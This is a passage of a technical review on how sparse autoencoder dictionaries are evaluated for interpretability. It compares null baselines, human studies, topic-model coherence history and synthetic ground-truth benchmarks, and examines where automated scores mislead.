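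In the model $M = G + \xi$, a null dictionary has almost no true quality $G$, so its score $M$ is nearly all discrepancy $\xi$. The score may still be useful for comparing dictionaries. Suppose three dictionaries with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2 score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The worthless dictionary scores high, but the best one still scores highest. The score becomes unreliable for comparison when good dictionaries barely beat the null, because noise or a small flaw can then reverse the order.

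### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the learned concepts by randomising the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs at many layers, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates. They compared five versions of each model:

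- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as the original weights, replaces every weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before training;
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise as the input vector for every token, so the same word gets a different vector each time.

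For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent fires. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. On the 70-million-parameter model, however, the random versions scored relatively low, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already found that autointerp separated trained from random models with a single layer. The gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, so the score is less useful on large models.

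Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. The experiment can't test loss recovered in the same way, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model with only twice as many latents as coordinates and 4 active latents per token. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the normal SAEs, but similar autointerp scores. A developer who chose by autointerp alone could have picked one of these much weaker SAEs.

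One simple measure did separate the trained and random models. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages where it fires most strongly. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero for a latent that fires on one token only, and 3 bits for a latent that fires equally on eight tokens. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as latents came to respond to more than single words. In the random models it tended to be lower and showed no such growth. A typical latent from a random model fired on "small", and another fired on the fragment "lat" in "latimes" and "Dovlatov".

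The difference between trained and random models is clearest in individual latents. In random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description predicted its firing. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average over 100 latents hides these broader latents because an easy single-word latent counts as much as an abstract one.

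Entropy would be a poor target by itself, though, because it was consistently high for the control, whose latents fire on unrelated tokens and have no sensible description. It is informative only alongside a good autointerp score.

### Why random weights still give readable latents

A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of concept directions, $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

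$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W g_j)$$

The strengths $a_j$ are the same, so just as few are active, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can search for the new directions $Wg_j$ as it would have searched for the old ones. A language model's input is made of tokens, so "this token is *small*" can still be a direction that an SAE can find after many random layers.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the equation leaves out. Heap and colleagues tested the effect of these steps on toy data and found that a random two-layer network may add sparse structure. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE needed far fewer active latents to describe data built from sparse features than to describe Gaussian noise, but afterward the two kinds of data were almost equally easy to describe. They leave open which of the two effects explains their results on language models.

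On this account, the SAE correctly picks up information about the input tokens that the random network carries. The high autointerp score is then evidence of structure in the text, and the mistake would be to treat it as evidence of learned computation. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a similar view from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the autointerp pipeline partly explained them.

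The outcome of a null test also depends on the domain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units, words, are also rare in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input.

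The control shows that autointerp scores still distinguish structure from noise, but a high average isn't evidence that an SAE found what the model learned in training. Nobody would choose an SAE trained on the wrong language model, but the high scores of single-word latents here make it more plausible that optimising autointerp would fill a trained model's SAE dictionary with such latents.

### Freezing half of the dictionary

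Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. Their baselines are dictionaries for the right model, so a search over SAEs could actually select one. They built three:

- The Frozen Decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it. The encoder trains normally.
- The Frozen Encoder does the reverse. Each latent's firing depends on a fixed random projection of the activation, and only the firing threshold and the decoder train.
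- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

They chose the last baseline after noticing that the directions move little early in ordinary training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its directions were still near their random starting values.

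The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each value is an average over three seeds.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
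| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but those figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder nearly matched it on probing but did much worse on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched it on editing but did worse on probing.

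The raw scores also make the baselines look closer to the trained SAE than they are. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL because it would leave everything else intact. The Frozen Decoder's margin above 0.5 was 87% of the trained SAE's on probing but only 25% on RAVEL.

RAVEL could barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One frozen run on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at exactly 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL. A small gap between trained and frozen SAEs at these sites is therefore weak evidence about random directions.

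Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' advantage over each baseline was statistically significant. It was significant in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. With three seeds per SAE, the non-significant results aren't good evidence that the baselines matched the trained SAEs. The explained variance result is unsurprising because reconstruction was the training target and the baselines had less freedom to improve it.

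### How random the baselines are

A null test is only as strong as the argument that the null can't have learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder is very unlikely to find real concepts. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any latent exactly matches a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$.

Partial matches are much easier, so the constraint limits learning but doesn't prevent it. Let $w$ and $g$ be unit vectors for a latent's starting direction and a concept's direction. In so many dimensions, they are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The latent may then move to $0.8w + 0.6g$, which respects the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this space.

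Results with stricter limits suggest that this freedom matters for editing. As the minimum similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. A fully frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions scored 0.562. Probing scores hardly changed with the limit, but probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder controls.

The same distinction matters for autointerp. The Soft-Frozen SAE scored 0.88 on average and the trained one 0.90, on a test where guessing gives 0.50, but the Soft-Frozen SAE had a trained encoder that could learn when to fire. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter null for a score based on firing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Autointerp therefore distinguished trained firing patterns from random ones, but it doesn't measure directions, so it could not show that the Soft-Frozen SAE's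 had hardly moved.

The 30% is still a warning for anyone who picks out readable latents, because random projections produced thousands of them if the 200 latents tested were typical. Sparse probing has a similar weakness. It searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best predicts a label, and among 74,000 random projections, some will predict it fairly well.

### High reconstruction, few recovered features

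Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations with known ground-truth features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK matched only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

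In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four SAE architectures, so it could not distinguish TopK, which recovered 43% of the features, from the others, which recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones, since rare features contribute little to the average error.

That doesn't hold on every synthetic dataset. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same architectures on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. Recovery there is the average similarity between each ground-truth feature and its closest latent.

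| Architecture, L0 target of 20 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the two columns rank the architectures identically. Explained variance greatly overstates how much each SAE recovered, but a developer who used it to choose among them would still have picked the best one. TopK's lead on synthetic data may not carry over to language models, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other architectures.

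### Scores that pass

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They propose random baselines as a routine check for new architectures. These baselines can also show which scores deserve more trust.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. A score that matches latents to human-annotated concepts dropped clearly for both nulls, and one that uses synthetic datasets fell almost to zero. Two other scores barely changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, so optimising it could favour an untrained SAE.

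Agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds may be another useful check. Like Heap and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high autointerp scores for SAEs on random language models. But those SAEs did not learn the same latents when retrained from a different seed.

Seed agreement also needs a null, because large random dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of the similarity expected between random dictionaries.

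### One description for many latents

An autointerp score can also be high for a dictionary full of near-duplicates, because the test scores each latent separately. If a hundred latents fire on plural nouns and are all described as "plural nouns", each can score as well as a single latent with that description.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. An invented example shows how a worse dictionary could score higher. Suppose 90 of 100 latents average 0.85 and the other ten average 0.60, for an overall average of 0.825. Replacing those ten with copies of a latent that scores 0.95 raises the overall average to 0.86, but the dictionary loses ten concepts.

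To see how common shared descriptions are, McCann reanalysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled for earlier research on circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 latents.

He also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice of latent. With $N$ latents, of which $n_a$ carry label $a$, the remaining uncertainty is

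$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

If four of eight latents share a label and the other four have unique ones, reading a label leaves an average of $\tfrac{4}{8} \times 2 = 1$ bit of uncertainty about which latent it describes, out of the 3 bits needed to identify one latent among eight. For the 722 latents, 2.85 of 9.50 bits remained, about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven latents.

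The 82.1% probably overstates the problem within any one dictionary. The sample combines two language models and many layers, and the "plural nouns" latents come from 18 places in them. The SAE at each place could reasonably have its own latent for plural nouns. Nearly all of the most common labels also concern grammatical number, so the sample covers a narrow range of concepts in great detail. And some experts added notes, such as "algebra contexts", that distinguish latents with the same label.

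McCann expects automated descriptions to collide at least as often, because automated pipelines write short phrases and choose them by a score that ignores collisions. This is a conjecture, since he measured no automated descriptions. But many of the machine-written descriptions that Heap and colleagues print are long. One begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Two such descriptions would rarely match word for word, even though both could fit thousands of latents. Counting exact matches might therefore give a low collision rate for descriptions that identify almost nothing.

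One of McCann's proposed remedies, dividing a latent's autointerp score by the number of latents with the same description, has a related weakness, since a language model could avoid the penalty by wording duplicate descriptions differently. His other remedy, discrimination scoring, is harder to evade. It finds neighbouring latents that fire on text similar to the target latent's, then tests whether a judge can use the target's description to tell passages where only the target fires from passages where only the neighbour fires. A description that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. The test costs roughly 32 times as much as ordinary scoring, and McCann has not yet run it.

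### Dominant latents and hidden duplicates

Latents with the same label may still differ in ways the label omits. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* looks for duplication in the latents themselves, as part of an attempt to define a good dictionary. It proposes that latents should be "atomic interpretable units", meaning that an explanation can assign credit to each one without splitting it further. That requires one concept per latent, one latent per concept, coverage of all the concepts, few active latents per input, and every latent firing on at least one input.

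Ordinary averages can miss violations because they weight all latents equally, even though some are far more active than others. The framework defines a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. If only two latents fire, with strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, their dominances are 44% and 56%. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation. A random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 would include at least one of those ten only about 3% of the time.

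The framework's test of monosemanticity, called DAME, samples latents at every level of dominance. A judge reads a latent's description and three passages on which the latent is weakly, moderately and strongly active, then ranks the passages by activation. Guessing succeeds one time in six. Ranking catches errors that yes-or-no scoring misses. In a check on 80 synthetic latents, some descriptions reversed strong and moderate activation. DAME preferred the correct description every time, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22 latents.

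Across hundreds of SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for BatchTopK, at 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no gap, possibly because they had a higher L0. The overall difference of 2.3 points is small, and the judge still did far better than chance on the dominant latents. But the lower accuracy is on the latents that matter most to users, since they contribute most to any explanation built from the dictionary.

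Dominant latents were also more often redundant. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had directions similar to those of other latents (cosine similarity above 0.7) 1.64 times as often as the average latent.

Some of these pairs split one direction between different contexts, which the paper calls feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times, out of 316 firings for the first and 57 for the second, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Where neither latent fired, adding either direction to the activation changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way.

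Sharding can leave reconstruction error and L0 unchanged, because usually only one of the two latents is active. Autointerp scores could even rise, since each latent fires in a narrower context that is easier to describe. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as expected from sharding. But the functional evidence comes from a single pair, so it is unknown how many of the others have the same effect on the model's output.

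## Studies in which people judged the concepts

The autointerp scores in the null tests came from language models standing in for human readers. Asking people is the closest thing to an independent check on whether a dictionary is interpretable, since interpretable means understandable to a person. Researchers also seldom if ever tune a dictionary to people's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to consult inside a training loop.

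The same expense keeps the studies small, often to a handful of latents per dictionary. People can also agree on a description that is wrong about the model. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 latents, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their rankings had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.865. This close agreement makes the ratings repeatable, but two experts can find the same interpretation plausible without knowing whether the language model uses the latent that way.

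### Topic models and the word-intrusion test

The longest record of such checks comes from topic models, which also discover concepts without labels. A topic model learns a set of topics from a collection of documents, and each topic gives high probability to certain words. The model represents every document as a mixture of topics, much as an SAE represents an activation as a sum of latents. Researchers used to judge these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it did not train on. Like reconstruction error, this measures how well the model fits the data, not whether people can make sense of the topics.

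*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of readability called word intrusion. A person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the other is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and are right about one time in six.

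"Reading Tea Leaves" compared three kinds of topic model, each trained with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder, a word that didn't belong to the topic. One low-scoring topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

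The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics scored worst when people judged them. Across the models, higher held-out likelihood was associated with lower word-intrusion scores. In a second test, workers read the start of a document and picked which of four topics didn't belong to it. Models with higher likelihood did no better on this test.

The correlated model may have done poorly partly because of the test. The model learns topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder can come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot. The comparison also covers only 18 trained models, but it shows that a researcher who picked the model with the best likelihood could easily have ended up with one of the less readable ones.

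### Automated coherence and the neural topic models

Chang and colleagues suggested building "a computational proxy that simulates human judgments", and the field soon settled on one. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how much more often two words occur near each other in a large reference corpus than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

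A topic scores well if its top words have high values with each other. Earlier studies found that such scores agreed with human judgements of older topic models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) surveyed forty papers on neural topic models, which are trained by gradient descent, in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* All forty papers claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation of the topics.

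Hoyle and colleagues had people judge topics from one classical model (LDA) and two neural ones (D-VAE and ETM), a comparison missing from earlier work. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the versions with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating it on a three-point scale. The researchers chose that number for statistical power, and by their calculation the eight workers per task in the 2009 study had been too few.

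D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. When people judged the topics, D-VAE did better on word intrusion, where it significantly beat ETM on the Wikipedia topics, but LDA did better on the ratings. Human scores also varied much less between models than NPMI scores did, with average intrusion accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8 throughout.

NPMI's correlation with human judgements of individual topics was still positive in every comparison, ranging from 0.17 to 0.48 depending on the task and the corpora. That is too weak for choosing between models. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of fifty topics and treated them as the output of two models. People's scores showed no matching difference in 31% to 48% of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets.

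One cause is that NPMI favours rare words. If two words each appear in 1% of text windows, and half the windows with one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.74. For two words that are a hundred times rarer but still share half their windows, the NPMI is 0.86. D-VAE's topics contained many unusual terms. Crowdworkers said they knew the words about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models.

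This finding partly reflects gaps in the raters' knowledge. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially. A topic of stock-market abbreviations ("otc", "nyse", "6mo") was rated only 1.60 out of 3, though a financial reporter might have found it clear. Raters also had trouble with familiar words. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which have no obvious connection unless one thinks of property listings. Both topics accurately reflected the newspaper's content. But NPMI still overstated the differences between models after the filtering, so unfamiliar words explain only some of the disagreement.

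Topic-modeling researchers validated a proxy for human judgment on one generation of models, stopped asking people, and then used the proxy to select a new generation with quite different topics. That sequence is worrying for SAEs. The experiment shows that a model can score much higher on NPMI without doing clearly better with readers. It doesn't show that selecting on NPMI made topics worse, since people judged only the winners of each search.

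### Ratings of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The two main human studies of SAEs date from 2024, and both tested architectures that improved the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that Gated SAEs often needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same loss recovered. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order without knowing which SAE or layer each came from, although a bug made them rate Gemma's attention SAEs separately. The raters tried to explain each latent's behaviour, mainly on the passages where it fired most strongly, and then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable.

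With those answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than the baseline's, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. The analysis compared ratings by the same person for the same site and layer, so a generous rater could not skew the result. The paper's conclusion that Gated latents are at least as interpretable as the baseline's is fair. Fidelity improved by a large amount, while interpretability improved slightly or not at all.

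Rajamanoharan and colleagues used nearly the same design to evaluate JumpReLU. They chose 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, covering three architectures (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), nine places in the model, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five blinded raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. JumpReLU had matched or beaten the other two on fidelity at a given L0, but the ratings were similar for all three.

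Architectures with "similar" ratings could still differ in quality. Each architecture received 135 ratings. If about half of them were "Yes", the 95% margin of error on the difference between two architectures would be roughly 12 percentage points, so the study could have missed a difference of ten points in either direction. Five ratings per SAE were also too few to show whether any particular SAE was good.

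The same paper also compared autointerp results for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, and these showed a small improvement from Gated to JumpReLU that the human study did not detect. The human sample may have been too small, or the improvement may have been real but too slight to matter to a reader. It may also have been specific to the automated test, which checked each description on the same passages used to write it. The topic-model results are ambiguous in the same way, and only a larger human sample can resolve this.

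Neither SAE study asked raters to predict anything, so a rater could find an explanation that fit the passages shown and answer "Yes" without learning that it failed on other passages.

### Scores without written explanations

Word intrusion avoids this weakness because each question has a right answer. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted it to SAEs. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words. This separates the quality of the latent from the quality of its description, whereas ordinary autointerp mixes the two.

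In the test, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent at about the same strength, and their active tokens are marked. The other activates different latents but not this one, and its marked tokens are chosen at random. A judge who guesses would pick out this odd passage 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from four TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, with 10 to 20 questions for most latents. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The higher score on the strongest activations suggests that studies that mainly show raters those activations, as the Gated study did, make latents look more readable than they are overall.

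Two of the people who built the test agreed well on a subset of 40 latents (a correlation of 0.87), though they are not typical readers. Paulo and Belrose then compared several automated scores with the human accuracies. In fuzzing, a judge reads a description of the latent and decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens of a passage. In detection, the judge decides whether it fires anywhere in the passage. Example embedding uses no description. A small network turns passages into vectors, and the score is high if passages that activate the latent are closer to each other than to the rest.

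| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned network | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, ordinary network | 0.42 |

Detection's correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy matters most for the rest of the evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues describe the autointerp score in SAEBench as similar to detection. They rely on an earlier finding that such judgements correlate with human ones. But detection accounts for only 23% of the variation in human accuracy between latents. Noise in the human scores can't be the main reason for the low correlation, since fuzzing reached 0.77 against the same scores.

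The format of the tests may explain some of the gap. The judge sees marked tokens in fuzzing and intruder detection, but not in detection. Marks can also give away answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, scored higher than the language models had. In the intruder test, the random marks on the fifth passage might likewise stand out to a judge who doesn't know what the latent means.

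The first row of the table is itself a small case of tuning. Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the network on about 300 latents that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The training made the network's vectors more alike for passages that activate the same latent. Its correlation with people rose from 0.42 to 0.78, which is real evidence of improvement because no human answers went into the training. Its correlation with fuzzing also rose, from 0.50 to 0.87, although fuzzing scores were used only to choose the latents. Because the network's score and the fuzzing score are now so closely related, a dictionary tuned on one would probably do well on the other.

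### Human ratings of tuned dictionaries

No known human study has rated dictionaries tuned directly on autointerp. Two papers come closest. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a penalty to TopK SAEs for vision models and chooses the strength that most raises a monosemanticity score without hurting reconstruction. This selects on an interpretability score, but the reported improvement is in that same score, measured on other data. Cui and colleagues raised autointerp by 3.8% on average with a reweighted loss, but a language model did the judging rather than people.

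Recent studies that involve people mostly use them to check something other than the dictionary. For *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which trains SAEs with a term meant to reduce absorption, three annotators repeated the whole autointerp procedure on 30 latents. Their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.74, and the paper uses this to justify the automated judge. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a better test, in which people read a description and pick which of two similar texts activates the latent. Participants did better with descriptions from a tuned explainer, but the tuning changed only the descriptions, not the latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares architectures in a blinded design much like those of 2024, with 25 latents from each SAE, but its raters are language models.

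A human study of a dictionary tuned to autointerp scores would be a good way to detect whether the search had found latents that suit the quirks of a language-model judge, as D-VAE's topics suited NPMI. If it had, people would do no better with these latents than with ordinary ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of latents that people call interpretable, researchers would need about 385 latents from each dictionary.

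Human raters would miss other failures, such as absorption, duplicate latents or a dictionary full of single-word latents, because they see the same evidence as the automated judge. Starting from the concept instead of the latent can reveal absorption, because researchers then also see the cases that a latent misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this with labels that people had already attached to images, so it needs no new raters. When one labelled attribute of an image changed, the matching latents sometimes tracked the change less well in wider dictionaries. SAEBench's autointerp scores rose with width, so human labels and automated scores may lead to different choices of dictionary, although the first result comes from vision models and the second from language models.

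## Tuning and automated search on synthetic models with known features

Human labels are always incomplete, but researchers who generate the activations know every concept in them and can check a dictionary against the full set. They can also train an SAE on such data in minutes, which makes a long search practical. In March 2026, David Chanin had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 run such a search. The ground-truth scores rose further than he had thought possible, but he could not show the same gains on a language model.

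### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Chanin's search used SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard configuration of the SynthSAEBench benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a generator that builds activations with 768 coordinates from 16,384 known directions. It makes each activation in three steps:

1. It decides which features are present. The most common has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and weak random correlations make some features appear together more or less often than chance.
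2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. They form 128 trees, in which a feature can have four children and the children go three levels deep. A child can appear only with its parent, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal.
3. It draws a strength for each remaining feature, scales each child's strength by its parent's, and adds up the directions multiplied by their strengths.

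On average, 34 features are present at once. A feature's direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. It is deliberately this small because language models probably contain more concepts than any SAE has latents. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

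The data satisfy the superposition hypothesis by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an architecture that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing the test does not guarantee that it will.

### What the ground-truth scores miss

The benchmark has two main scores. GT-MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, concerns directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

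$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096} |d_j \cdot g_{m(j)}|$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $g_{m(j)}$ is the direction of its partner, both of length one. GT-F1 concerns firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction, and averages

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

over the latents. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires.

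Absorption lowers both scores. In the earlier example with "starts with S" and "short", the parent latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. The child latent's direction is halfway between two true directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so the MCC of the pair is 0.85.

However, MCC doesn't measure the encoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked at true features whose directions an SAE had matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For up to 77% of these features in a degraded SAE, and even for 9% in a well-trained one, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. A random dictionary would also score roughly 0.15 on MCC, because with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, any random direction is fairly close to one of them.

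F1 doesn't penalize duplicates, because several latents can share the same closest feature. A dictionary with 4,096 copies of one perfect latent would get an F1 of 1. MCC would penalize the copies because it matches each feature to only one latent, and the benchmark also has a separate uniqueness score. F1 also counts any activation above zero as firing, so it doesn't measure whether the latent's strength is right.

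Neither score penalises an SAE for the features it leaves out. Chanin built an artificial SAE from the true directions and strengths of the first 4,096 features. It scores exactly 1 on both, although it has no latent for three quarters of the features.

The scores can also move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every architecture. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that directions and firing patterns match the truth best at different values of L0. A developer who tunes L0 on one score will therefore get less than the best achievable result on the other.

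### Good reconstruction from chance overlaps

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at several levels of L0, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features' directions and firing patterns best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

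Matryoshka SAEs did much worse in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues, but those results aren't directly comparable with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that recovery figures depend on the generator and on the rule for matching latents to features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained their Matryoshka SAEs with an improved term for reviving latents that have stopped firing, which helped most at low L0.

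To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of coordinates from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer coordinates force the feature directions to overlap more, which should make the features harder to separate. Explained variance fell for the other architectures, as expected, but rose for matching pursuit even as its MCC and F1 fell.

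A calculation with random vectors suggests how this can happen. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, which contains no features, the best-aligned of 4,096 random directions has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.13, and subtracting that component removes 1.7% of the vector's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22 and one subtraction removes 5%. A matching pursuit SAE with an L0 of 25 repeats this step 25 times, each time picking the direction that best fits what is left. It can therefore reconstruct a good part of an activation from directions unrelated to its contents, and it can reconstruct more when the same number of directions share fewer dimensions.

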